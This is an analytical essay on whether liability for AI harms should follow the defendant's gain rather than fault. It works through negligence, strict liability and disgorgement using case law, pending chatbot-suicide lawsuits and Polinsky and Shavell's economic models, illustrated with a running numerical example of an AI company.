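# Should Liability for AI Harms Follow Benefit Rather Than Fault?

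## How liability works now, and three ways it could follow benefit

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. When an AI system injures someone, courts usually decide who must pay by asking who caused the injury and whether that person or company was careless. They then base the payment on the victim's loss. Under the alternative, whoever gains from the AI system pays for the harm, or pays an amount that depends on the gain. Judges have long made certain wrongdoers give up their profits, but other parts of this approach are proposals from economists, philosophers and legal scholars, many of whom did not have AI in mind.

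Most claims for injury fall under tort law, the body of law on wrongs between private parties. One purpose of tort liability is compensation, which moves the cost of an injury off the victim. Another is deterrence. A company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks, test for them and build protections before release, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* put it in August 2026. A policy can achieve one purpose without the other. An insurance fund can compensate victims without making anyone more careful, and a fine that goes to the treasury can make companies more careful without compensating victims.

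### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a person is liable only for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a person who causes harm must pay for it even after taking every reasonable precaution. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a blaster whose flying rubble hits a passer-by and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that American law reserves strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even in careful hands. Negligence and strict liability are both harm-based, meaning that the victim's loss determines how much the liable person must pay.

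Negligence needs a test of how much care is reasonable. The best-known one comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is due when it costs less than the expected harm it averts:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost (the "burden") of the precaution, L is the loss if the accident happens, and P is the probability of the accident. Many precautions only reduce the risk, and for those P is the drop in probability. Someone who omits a precaution that passes this test is negligent.

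Suppose an AI product earns its company $100 million a year, before any spending on safety or payments to victims. Each year there is a 10% chance that it causes an accident with losses of $60 million. A safeguard costing $4 million a year would cut that chance to 2%. Expected harm would fall from $6 million a year to $1.2 million, a saving of $4.8 million for an outlay of $4 million, so the safeguard is worth buying and a company that skips it is negligent under the Hand formula. The company's own expected costs look like this:

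| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $6 million in expected liability | $4 million for the safeguard |
| Strict liability | $6 million in expected liability | $4 million for the safeguard plus $1.2 million in expected liability, or $5.2 million |

The company buys the safeguard under either rule. Under negligence, it spends $4 million to avoid $6 million of liability, and it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, because it took due care. Under strict liability, it still pays for those accidents, but there are fewer of them. If the safeguard cost $5 million, the company would not buy it under either rule. A court applying the Hand formula would not require it, and a strictly liable company would pay $6.2 million with it, including $1.2 million for the remaining accidents, compared with $6 million without it.

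The standard result in the economics of accidents is that strict liability and negligence both lead injurers to take the efficient level of care. Coleman's *The Structure of Tort Law*, a 1988 review of books by Steven Shavell and by William Landes and Richard Posner, explains why. Strict liability puts the whole social cost of an activity on the person who chooses how to carry it out, who then has every reason to weigh that cost correctly. Negligence makes it expensive to take less than the efficient level of care. The result holds where only the injurer can prevent the accident. Where victims can take precautions too, strict liability needs a defence of contributory negligence (a careless victim loses the claim), or victims have too little reason to protect themselves.

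The argument depends heavily on the assumption that victims collect damages. If they recover in only some accidents, the safeguard saves a strictly liable company less, and the company stops buying it once the recovery rate drops below about 83%. Under negligence the rate can fall to about 67% first, because buying the safeguard removes all of the company's liability rather than four fifths of it. This favours negligence only if recovery rates are equal under the two rules, and they may well not be, because a negligence plaintiff has to prove carelessness as well as harm. The calculation is also for a company that knows its risks and minimises its costs, and Coleman complains that Shavell's book offers no empirical evidence that liability rules have much effect on behaviour.

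### Care level and activity level

The two rules differ in who pays for the accidents that happen even when everyone has been careful. In the example, these accidents cost $1.2 million a year, which the victims bear under negligence and the company bears under strict liability.

The difference doesn't change what the company does with a product earning $100 million, but it does for a product with the same risks that earns $5 million. Under negligence, the company buys the safeguard, keeps $1 million and stays in business, while its victims lose $1.2 million. Under strict liability, it would lose $200,000 a year, so it withdraws the product. If nobody outside the company gains from the product, withdrawal is the better outcome, because the product costs more than it is worth even when the company takes every sensible precaution. Economists say that both rules control the care level (how carefully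 someone does a thing), but only strict liability controls the activity level (how much of it they do).

A judge could apply the Hand formula to the activity itself and ask whether the product was worth running at all, but judges rarely do. Weil gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed so large a vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow in AI cases. A developer that runs all the usual tests before release would probably escape liability for later misuse, even if its engineers knew that the guardrails were unlikely to hold. Weil therefore wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) as an abnormally dangerous activity.

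Courts also need to know less under strict liability. To apply the Hand formula, a jury must estimate both the harm and the cost of preventing it, and the company knows far more than any jury about that cost. Under strict liability, the jury can leave the comparison to the company. Strict liability brings more claims, but each is cheaper to decide, and Coleman notes that it is unclear which effect is larger.

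### How AI harms reach the courts in late 2026

Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most scholars who have written on the question want something stricter, but Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because it covers harms that don't involve a sale, such as those from stolen models or from systems that a developer uses only internally. But negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, so a consumer may have no claim when a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud them. Proving carelessness is also expensive. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer it solely from the fact that a model had clearly malfunctioned, for instance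 by encouraging a child to commit suicide.

The main alternative in current lawsuits is products liability, which makes sellers liable for injuries from defective products, sometimes without proof of fault. It doesn't cover services. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product. Much of the litigation is about whether chatbots should be treated the same way.

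The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued Google and the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Her claims included negligence, product liability and unjust enrichment, which is a claim to recover a benefit that someone holds at another's expense without a legal basis (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and accepted that the app could count as a product (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). The ruling is one trial judge's view at an early stage, and no jury decided the claims because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with four related ones.

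In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is still pending, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In February 2026 the California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped *Raine* with eleven similar cases. By 1 December the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. The families say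 that the company put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and that such design choices are defects.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In a federal case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has raised a classic negligence defence, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

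The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to go further and impose strict liability on AI makers in general under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that targeted changes to existing law would be enough, rather than a new regime.

### Three meanings of "follow the benefits"

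Calo's remark shows that benefit already matters in this area of law, but in the defendant's favour. The usefulness of an activity is a reason for courts not to impose strict liability, and under the Hand formula a company may skip a precaution that would sacrifice a lot of value. Ramakrishnan sees it as a strength of negligence that courts can consider externalised benefits, meaning value that a developer creates for other people without being paid for it. People who want liability to follow benefit instead treat a gain as a reason to pay. Their proposal can mean at least three different things.

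Benefit may set the size of the payment. Under gain-based liability, the defendant pays what it gained, which could be more or less than the victim lost. Disgorgement is the legal term for an order to give up the profit from a wrong. In the running example, the accident costs its victims $60 million, but the payment would depend on the company's gain rather than their loss.

Benefit may also determine who pays. An AI system often reaches the public through several parties. A developer trains the model, a cloud provider hosts it, a deployer builds it into a product, and a user gives it a task. Axios describes a business that builds an agent on an open model in the cloud, and asks which party should pay when the agent harms another company. Under benefit-based attribution, whoever profits from the activity would pay. The amount can stay at $60 million.

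Liability could also follow benefit through a common pool. Everyone who gains from AI would pay in according to how much they gain, and injured people would draw on the pool without having to find a particular defendant. Ramakrishnan cites a 2019 proposal by Jin Yoshikawa for universal no-fault social insurance, which would replace most lawsuits over the AI injuries it covers. Such a scheme would follow benefit only if contributions depended on how much each payer gains from AI, since the same insurance could be funded by general taxation.

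It is tempting to think of all this as a replacement for fault, and the question of whether liability should follow benefit *rather than* fault encourages that. But each version works with a fault requirement or without one:

| What benefit decides | With a fault requirement | Without a fault requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The amount | The company gives up its gain only if it skipped the safeguard | The company gives up its gain after any accident |
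| The payer | The party that profits pays the $60 million if it, or someone working for it, was careless | The party that profits pays the $60 million even if everyone was careful |
| The funding of a pool | Victims draw on the pool if they show that carelessness caused their injury | Victims draw on the pool if they show that an AI system caused their injury |

The proposals also need different arguments. Many people think nobody should profit from a wrong. That argument presupposes a wrong, so it gives little reason to take profits from a company that bought the safeguard and had an accident anyway. Many also think that whoever takes the profits of a risky business should bear its losses. This argument doesn't require a wrong, but it only addresses who should pay and gives no reason to charge more or less than the $60 million. A pool is harder to justify because it takes money from companies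 whose products have hurt nobody.

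## When the law takes away a gain

Courts already make some people pay according to what they gained rather than what someone else lost. A person who receives money by mistake has to return it, even though nobody did anything wrong. A person who profits by violating someone's rights may have to hand over the profit, even if the victim lost nothing. Lawyers have often called both remedies "restitution", which makes it seem that courts take profits from people who did nothing wrong more readily than they do.

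### Returning a benefit that has no legal basis

Suppose a customer mistypes an account number and sends $10,000 to a stranger. The customer can get the money back through a claim for unjust enrichment, which requires that the stranger received a benefit, that it came at the customer's expense, and that the stranger has no legal ground for keeping it, such as a gift or a contract. The stranger doesn't have to be at fault, and the customer's own carelessness doesn't defeat the claim. The stranger may have a defence if they relied on the payment in good faith, for instance by spending it on something they would not otherwise have bought.

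Wonnell (1998), in *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, gives an economic reason for this rule. If payers lost the whole sum whenever they made a mistake, they would put too much effort into avoiding mistakes, and recipients would have a reason to keep quiet about them or even cause them. A misdirected payment usually does no real harm beyond the trouble of reversing it. Wonnell concludes that the payer has a claim because a mistake shouldn't strip people of all their rights in the money, not because the recipient gained. Similarly, someone who builds a house on the wrong plot may recover some of the cost from the landowner, but Wonnell sees no reason to award more than the cost if the house looks especially good there.

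The leading American statement of these rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow its Restatements but don't have to. Under section 1, a person who is unjustly enriched at another's expense is liable in restitution. The Institute reads "unjust" narrowly. *Polluter Disgorges* (Montgomery, 2022) explains that an enrichment is unjust only if it lacks an adequate legal ground, and a judge's sense that it is unfair is not enough.

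Accident victims rarely qualify for this claim. The AI company in the running example earns $100 million a year from customers who pay under valid contracts. An accident that costs bystanders $60 million destroys that value rather than transferring it to the company.

### Giving up the profit of a wrong

Under section 3 of the Restatement, nobody may profit from their own wrong. The classic cases involve property. In *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (Kentucky, 1936), a man opened a cave to tourists, and about a third of it turned out to lie under a neighbour's land. The neighbour had no way into the cave and lost nothing from the tours. The court still awarded the neighbour a third of the profits, as recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

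In *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen* (Washington, 1946), Olwell had sold an egg-packing business to the defendant but kept an egg-washing machine, which he stored next door. The defendant took the machine out and used it without asking. When Olwell found out, he offered to sell it for $600, the defendant offered $25, and the talks failed. The court calculated that the defendant had saved $1,560 by not having workers wash the eggs by hand. This was more than Olwell had claimed, so the final award was $900. In *Restitutionary Damages as Corrective Justice* (2000), the legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib points out that Olwell got 50% more for the use of the machine than he had asked for the machine itself. Weinrib thinks the court should have awarded a fair rent, because Olwell had a right to the machine but no right to have anyone wash eggs by hand.

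Breaking a contract rarely leads to disgorgement. The best-known exception is *Attorney General v. Blake* (2000), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. George Blake was a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union. He had signed an undertaking never to disclose official information, but published an autobiography in 1990. His publisher had promised him £150,000 and still owed him about £90,000. The information in the book was no longer secret, and the government could show no financial loss, but the judges held by four to one that it could claim his profits from the breach. They stressed that such orders are exceptional and that the claimant must have a legitimate interest in stopping the defendant from profiting. The American equivalent, section 39 of the Restatement, applies only when a breach is deliberate and profitable and ordinary damages would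 not adequately protect the other party.

How much a wrongdoer pays depends largely on their state of mind. Section 51 defines a conscious wrongdoer as someone who knows they are violating the claimant's rights, or who acts despite a known risk of violating them.

| Situation | What the defendant usually owes under the Restatement |
|---|---|
| Received a benefit by mistake, without fault | The benefit, subject to defences such as good-faith reliance |
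| Used or took someone's property innocently | The market value of the use or the thing taken |
| Did so as a conscious wrongdoer | The net profit due to the wrong, or the market value if that is higher |

In its commentary on section 3, the Institute explains that courts ordinarily make only conscious wrongdoers disgorge their profits, because innocent or merely negligent people don't need the extra deterrent. But trustees and others who owe a duty of loyalty must give up profits from a breach even if they acted honestly.

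"Net" profit means the defendant can subtract costs. Under section 51, even a conscious wrongdoer may get credit for the ordinary expenses of the business, but usually not for their own labour or for money spent on committing the wrong itself. Weinrib describes an older version of this distinction in cases about mining on someone else's land. A trespasser who spends $70,000 to extract $100,000 of gold owes $30,000 if the trespass was innocent and the full $100,000 if it was wilful.

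Courts must also separate the profit due to the wrong from the rest, which is called apportionment. The claimant has to offer evidence for a reasonable estimate, and any remaining uncertainty counts against the defendant. A survey of the cave was enough to apportion the profit in *Edwards*, but the profits of most businesses are harder to divide.

### A victim without a loss

American courts have recently considered, in securities cases, whether a claimant needs to have lost anything. In the 1970s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began asking courts to order disgorgement, the surrender of wrongful gains, from people who broke securities law. The money often went to the Treasury, and the sums often exceeded the wrongdoer's profits. In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court held that such disgorgement was a penalty, so the SEC had five years to bring a case. In *Liu v. SEC*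 (2020), the Court let the SEC continue to seek disgorgement, but only of net profits and only to award to victims.

*Liu* left open who counts as a victim. Ongkaruck Sripetch had run frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies, including schemes to buy shares, talk up the price and sell. The SEC asked for more than $4.1 million. Sripetch objected that the SEC had no evidence that investors had lost money, so there were no victims to receive an award. The trial judge thought the SEC had shown losses, and Sripetch had to repay more than $3 million, according to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court backs SEC in fight over ‘disgorgement’ power* (2026). The appeals court said the SEC didn't need to show losses.

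On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on the cave and egg-washing machine cases, and on a 1946 case about a coal company that had a right to run trains over someone's land but also used the railway for coal from elsewhere. The landowner admitted to almost no inconvenience but still got $500. Sripetch argued that disgorgement is meant to restore the status quo. Gorsuch replied that when a wrongdoer gains and nobody loses, a court can't restore both sides. It must either take the gain away, as courts traditionally have, or let the wrongdoer keep it.

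The ruling still requires a victim whose legal rights the defendant violated. Business groups worried that the SEC might seek profits from violations that infringe no investor's rights. The Court did not decide whether it can, because Sripetch hadn't disputed that he violated investors' rights. It also didn't decide whether a law that Congress passed six months after *Liu* lets the SEC keep the money again. Justice Clarence Thomas thinks the SEC's use of disgorgement looks like a system of fines and that defendants should have a right to a jury. In a separate opinion, he noted that the SEC won disgorgement orders worth $6.1 billion in 2024 and returned only $345 million to victims. The SEC said it had collected less than the amount ordered and that 88% of what it collects is earmarked for distribution.

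### *Babstock*: carelessness without damage

The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Atlantic Lottery Corporation Inc. v. Babstock* (2020) that people who have suffered no loss cannot claim a careless company's profits merely because they were exposed to its product.

Atlantic Lottery, owned by the governments of Canada's four Atlantic provinces, approved licences for video lottery terminals, the electronic gambling machines found in bars. Douglas Babstock wanted to bring a class action for everyone who had paid to play them in Newfoundland and Labrador. He said the machines were deceptive and the company had negligently failed to warn players of risks including addiction and suicidal thoughts. He also said it had broken a contract to provide safe games and been unjustly enriched. He asked for six years of profits, which the plaintiffs put at $60–90 million a year, according to MLT Aikins'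 *A Long Waive Goodbye*.

The plaintiffs did not claim that the machines had injured any particular player. Lipton and Weber, who represented the winning side, report in *Atlantic Lottery Corporation Inc. v. Babstock* (2020) that the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted leaving this out on purpose. Proving addiction and its causes player by player would have been difficult in a class action. Instead, the plaintiffs relied on "waiver of tort", an old name for claiming a wrongdoer's gain rather than one's own loss. They argued that it was a claim in its own right, so they needed to show only that the defendant had been careless and had profited. A 2004 decision in Ontario had treated this theory as viable, and two lower courts let the case go ahead.

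All nine Supreme Court judges rejected the theory. Justice Russell Brown, writing for the majority, distinguished restitution for unjust enrichment, which returns a benefit that passed from the claimant to the defendant, from disgorgement, which is a remedy for certain wrongs. A plaintiff who wants disgorgement must first establish a wrong. Negligence is not a complete wrong until it causes damage, because people have no general right to be free of unreasonable risks, only a right not to suffer damage from them. Disgorgement for carelessness that had hurt nobody would be a remedy arising out of "legal nothingness", a phrase quoted in Blakes' *SCC Waves Goodbye to Waiver of Tort*.

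Brown also asked why the money should go to these plaintiffs. Stewart McKelvey's *Game over for waiver of tort* explains that the loss normally connects a victim to a particular defendant. Without a loss, nothing distinguishes one player from the thousands of others who faced the same risk, and each could claim the company's entire profit.

The judges disagreed only about the contract claim, which failed by five votes to four. The majority held that disgorgement for breach of contract is available only when other remedies are inadequate, for example because the loss can't be expressed in money. Gamblers' losses can be expressed in money. The four dissenting judges would have let the contract claim proceed because they thought disgorgement can be available even without a loss. The unjust enrichment claim failed because the players had paid under a contract, which is a legal ground for keeping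 the money.

*Babstock* is consistent with *Sripetch* because trespass and the wrongful use of someone's property are wrongs even if the owner loses nothing, whereas negligence requires damage. The Canadian court did not decide whether a plaintiff who has suffered damage from negligence could choose the defendant's profits instead of compensation, a question that Fasken's *The Supreme Court Tightens The Rules For Disgorgement Or Gain-Based Remedies* (2020) discusses.

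### Who has a right to the gain?

Weinrib had given an answer to that open question 20 years earlier. The principle that wrongdoers shouldn't keep their profits explains why the defendant should lose the money, but not why the plaintiff should get it rather than a charity or the state. For Weinrib, the same reason has to justify both taking the money from the defendant and giving it to the plaintiff. Private law corrects an injustice between two people, so a plaintiff may claim a gain only if the right that the defendant infringed included the chance to make that gain.

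Ownership includes that chance. The owner of a machine has the right to decide who uses it and on what terms, and so has a right to what its use is worth. But a pedestrian's right not to be injured does not include a right to earn money from a driver's speeding. If the driver injures them, they lose their health but not a business opportunity.

Weinrib argues against a proposal by the English scholars Robert Goff and Gareth Jones to make wrongdoers give up any benefit they would not have gained but for the wrong. He replies that negligence law requires more than this kind of causation before a victim can recover a loss. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), the plaintiff would not have been hurt if the railway's staff had been careful, but she lost because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. Weinrib argues that causation alone shouldn't be enough to recover a gain either.

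The argument also covers savings. Suppose a factory could have avoided a nuisance by buying equipment that costs more than the harm to its neighbour. The neighbour can claim for the harm but not for the price of the equipment, because the factory had a duty to avoid the harm but could choose how to do so. Weinrib concedes that this is harder to maintain under the Hand formula, where the cost of the precaution is part of the definition of negligence. He responds by rejecting the formula as an account of negligence.

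In *The Purpose of Awarding Restitutionary Damages*, a reply published in the same journal issue, the law professor James Gordley (2000) agrees that owners can usually claim gains and that accident victims usually can't, but he objects to the reasoning. Societies recognise property to allocate resources and to give people a reason to produce and look after them, and Gordley thinks that only this purpose can show which gains belong to an owner. Someone who moves into another person's house takes the benefit that ownership is meant to provide, while someone who pollutes the house only interferes with that benefit. Gordley also doubts that every trespasser should pay for their gain. If the owner of a gold mine needs to run a water pipe across a strip of a neighbour's land, most people would want the neighbour to be compensated for the inconvenience, but few would give the neighbour half the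 gold.

Weinrib and Gordley disagree most about deliberate wrongs. Weinrib would let the victim of a hired thug claim the thug's fee, because the thug treated the victim's body as something to sell. Gordley calls this a metaphor, since taking money to hurt someone doesn't mean selling something that belongs to the victim. He argues that if Weinrib's reasoning were valid, everyone who gains by intentionally violating a right would owe the gain to the victim, and the line between property and other rights would disappear.

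I think Gordley has the stronger argument about the thug, but his test has a drawback because it makes the answer depend on what property rights are for, which is least clear when the property is new.

### Two AI companies

Suppose a company infringes copyright by training a model on a photo archive without a licence. Whether training on copyrighted material is infringement is a separate question. A licence would have cost $2 million, taking equivalent photographs would have cost $8 million, and the model earns $100 million a year.

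This resembles the egg-washing machine. The archive's owner had the right to charge for its use, so Weinrib would award the $2 million licence fee. The method in *Olwell* would give $8 million, the expense the company avoided. If the company had known that it had no right to the photographs, or had ignored a known risk, section 51 would also let the owner claim the profit attributable to the photographs. If a court traced 5% of the $100 million to the archive, the award for one year would be $5 million. A company that had honestly relied on a seller's false claim to own the archive would owe $2 million under the Restatement's general rules. Under the American copyright statute, however, even an innocent infringer may have to give up attributable profits. The owner doesn't have to prove carelessness under either set of rules.

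Suppose the company from the running example releases a dangerous model without the $4 million safeguard. If no accident happens, people exposed to the danger have no claim to the company's profits under *Babstock*. If an accident happens, the victims can claim their $60 million. Could they choose the company's gain instead?

Victims would seldom want to claim the company's gain instead of their own losses. A careful company would still have sold the product and earned $96 million instead of $100 million, so the carelessness brought in only $4 million. In any year with an accident, the saving is smaller than the loss, because under the Hand formula a company is negligent only if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would avert, and that expected harm is smaller than the full loss. The gain becomes attractive to victims when they can't prove most of their losses, when the company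 has skipped the safeguard for many years, or when no safeguard would have been enough and a careful company would not have released the model. In the last case, the whole $100 million comes from the wrong.

Even then, existing law gives victims little basis for claiming the developer's gain. They had a right not to be injured, and neither Weinrib nor Gordley would normally treat that as a right to the developer's revenue. Section 44 of the Restatement allows claims to gains from violating rights other than property, but only when the defendant consciously interfered with those rights.

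The case is harder when a company skipped the safeguard because it expected lawsuits to cost less. Weinrib suggests in a footnote that such a company could have to pay what it saved, because it knowingly disregarded the victims' rights. His example is Ford, which didn't recall cars with unsafe fuel tanks after calculating that a recall would cost $100 million more than it was worth. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the court cut to $3.5 million. Gordley thinks this footnote undermines Weinrib's theory. If knowingly disregarding someone's rights is enough to create a claim to the saving, the company should owe the money even when the accident never happens, a result that *Babstock* later ruled out. Weinrib himself sees another problem in having many victims divide one gain, which a large AI accident would also raise.

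### Whether benefit can replace fault

Courts can order disgorgement, which makes a defendant give up a gain, without proof of fault, but only if the defendant wronged the claimant. An innocent trespasser owes the value of using the land, and an honest trustee may have to hand over a profit. Both have violated the claimant's rights, and carelessness or bad faith affects at most the amount they owe. A person who receives a mistaken payment must return it even without having done anything wrong, but owes only what came from the payer. Neither kind of claim makes a company pay for an injury merely because it profits from the activity that caused it.

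In the 1990s, Mississippi made the most ambitious attempt to go further. Smokers had repeatedly lost tort cases against tobacco companies, so the state sued for unjust enrichment instead. As Montgomery describes it, Mississippi argued that the companies had grown richer by leaving the state to pay for the illnesses their products caused, and that justice required them to reimburse it. The state didn't allege that they had breached any duty, so its theory comes close to letting benefit replace fault. The companies settled for $3.3 billion before a court could rule on the theory, and some commentators doubt it would have survived a trial. Under the Restatement's narrower approach, Mississippi would have needed to show that the companies were legally obliged to pay the medical bills, which unjust enrichment alone could not establish.

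## Whether giving up the gain makes a company careful

Accident victims can rarely claim what a careless company gained, but a legislature could let them. This remedy, which economists have studied in detail, is much better suited to people who deliberately take something than to companies that have accidents. Its appeal is that a company that can never profit from cutting corners on safety seems to have no reason to cut them.

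### When the harm is certain

The main analysis is Polinsky and Shavell's working paper *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (1993), which a journal published the following year. In their model, each person in a large population decides whether to do something that would certainly bring them a gain, *g*, and cause someone else a harm, *h*. Everyone knows their own *g* and *h* and cares only about how much money they can expect to end up with. An act is undesirable when *g* is smaller than *h*, and an ideal rule would deter those acts and no others.

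Suppose first that courts measure everything correctly and impose liability only for undesirable acts, which is the model's version of negligence. Someone who would gain $1,000 by causing $10,000 of harm ends up $9,000 worse off under harm-based liability. Under gain-based liability, they hand over the $1,000 and break even. Polinsky and Shavell assume that people who can only break even won't act, so both measures deter the same acts. If the gain is larger than the harm, the person isn't negligent, pays nothing and goes ahead, which is the right result.

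Without a fault requirement, damages based on harm and damages based on gain lead people to act differently. Someone who would gain $10,000 by causing $1,000 of harm should go ahead, and under harm-based strict liability they do, because they can pay for the harm and keep $9,000. Under gain-based strict liability they would lose the whole $10,000, so they don't act. Gain-based strict liability deters every other harmful act in the same way, however useful the act is. Polinsky and Shavell are not surprised that the law seems never to combine strict liability with gain-based damages.

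### How a $50 mistake undoes deterrence

Courts make mistakes about both gains and harms, for reasons explained later in the discussion of widely spread gains. Suppose someone gains $1,000 from a negligent act and knows that the court will put the gain at $950. They would pay $950 and keep $50, so they go ahead. They would do so whether the harm were $2,000 or $200,000, because the payment doesn't depend on the harm.

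Suppose someone gains $1,000 by causing $200,000 of harm. Under harm-based liability, a court could value the harm at half its true size and still charge them 100 times the gain. Errors in valuing harm change what people do only when the harm is close to the gain, and then the net loss to society is small. If the harm were $1,050 and the person expected the court to value it at $950, they might go ahead, but the net loss to society would be only $50.

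Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the difference with a simulated population of one million people. Gains and harms each range evenly from $1 to $100, independently of each other. Welfare is total gains minus total harms from the acts people choose to do. The rule is negligence, and people know in advance what mistake the court will make in their case.

| Largest mistake by the court | Welfare under gain-based liability | Welfare under harm-based liability |
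|---|---|---|
| None | $16.665 million | $16.665 million |
| $1 for gains, $1 for harms | $11.270 million (down 32%) | $16.658 million (down less than 1%) |
| $1 for gains, $25 for harms | $10.795 million (down 35%) | $15.948 million (down 4%) |

Most of the 32% loss comes from the third of the population whose gain the court undervalues by $1. Those people all go ahead, including some who gain $2 by causing $100 of harm. A smaller mistake would hardly help, because even if the court undervalued their gain by only one cent, they would still be slightly better off acting.

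These results depend on people being able to predict the court's mistake. If they know only the range of possible mistakes, overvaluations and undervaluations tend to cancel out. Someone whose harm is far above their gain is then certain to lose in court and can expect to pay what they gained, so in the model they don't act. Gain-based liability still does worse when the harm is only slightly above the gain. A court finds negligence only when it values the gain below the harm, so a payment equal to the assessed gain is always smaller than one equal to the harm, and the person may also escape liability altogether. A large company with experienced lawyers can probably predict some mistakes, such as courts routinely leaving out a type of benefit.

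### When the harm is only a risk

Gain-based liability works less well for accidents, even if courts never make a mistake. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an act that brings in $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. The expected harm is $250, so nobody should do it. But a person who gives up the gain only when the harm occurs can expect to pay $50 and keep $50. Under harm-based liability, the expected payment is $250, so the person doesn't do it.

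The same problem arises when the gain is the money saved by skipping a precaution. Levmore and Stuntz (1990), in *Remedies and Incentives in Private and Public Law*, imagine a precaution that costs $50 and would prevent $55 of expected harm. Without it, there is a 75% chance that somebody gets hurt. If the defendant must give up the $50 when somebody is hurt but keeps it otherwise, the expected payment is $37.50, which is cheaper than taking the precaution. Ordinary damages make up for the times when nobody is hurt because they are often much larger than the cost of preventing the injury.

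The AI company in the running example earns $100 million a year, and a $4 million safeguard would cut its yearly chance of a $60 million accident from 10% to 2%. The table shows the company's expected yearly spending on the safeguard and liability combined. For simplicity, the table does not subtract the cost of the safeguard when calculating the profit the company would give up.

| What the company pays after an accident | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? |
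|---|---|---|---|
| The victims' $60 million loss, if it was negligent | $6 million | $4 million | Yes |
| The $4 million it saved, if it was negligent | $0.4 million | $4 million | No |
| The victims' $60 million loss, in every case | $6 million | $5.2 million | Yes |
| Its whole profit of $100 million, in every case | $10 million | $6 million | Yes |
| Its whole profit if that is only $40 million, in every case | $4 million | $4.8 million | No |

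Taking away the $4 million the company saved falls far short of making it careful, because the company would have to spend $4 million to avoid an expected bill of $400,000. This is true even if courts make no mistakes and the company expects none.

Taking the whole profit after any accident makes this company careful, but only because its profit is large. The safeguard lowers the chance of losing that $100 million by eight percentage points, so the company would spend up to $8 million on it, though it prevents only $4.8 million in expected harm. If the profit were below $50 million, the company would not buy the safeguard at its actual price of $4 million. The incentive matches the harm only if the profit is $60 million, the same as the victims' loss. If an accident would cost victims $6 billion instead, the company would still spend no more than $8 million on the safeguard.

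A fault requirement would prevent the overspending, because a company that bought the precautions required under the Hand formula would owe nothing. It would also make taking the whole profit harder to justify, since the company gained only $4 million by being careless.

The whole-profit rule also does little to change activity levels. With a 10% chance of an accident, it works like a 10% tax on profit, which never makes a profitable product unprofitable. Under harm-based strict liability, the company withdraws the version of the product that earns only $5 million, because that profit wouldn't cover the harm. Under the whole-profit rule, the company sells that version without the safeguard, expects to keep $4.5 million and leaves its victims with expected losses of $6 million. Polinsky and Shavell's worry that gain-based strict liability would stop useful activities applies only to harms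 that are certain or very likely.

### Charging more than the gain

Much of this trouble comes from taking only the gain, and Polinsky and Shavell themselves suggest a way around it. A court could charge a negligent defendant the gain plus a supplement large enough to make up for most cases where the court undervalues the gain. They like this option because lawsuits are expensive. In American tort cases not involving cars, they report, legal costs came to nearly a dollar for every dollar of liability, and they expect smaller payments to cost less to impose. A payment that deters carelessness but is less than the victim's loss could therefore be better than full damages.

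In Polinsky and Shavell's simulation, a supplement of $1 would be enough to stop anyone found negligent from profiting by going ahead, because no court undervalues a gain by more than that. Welfare would then be the same as under harm-based liability in every row of the table. They don't report this calculation, but it follows from their assumptions. The 32% loss is therefore a strong reason not to take exactly the gain, but little reason not to take somewhat more.

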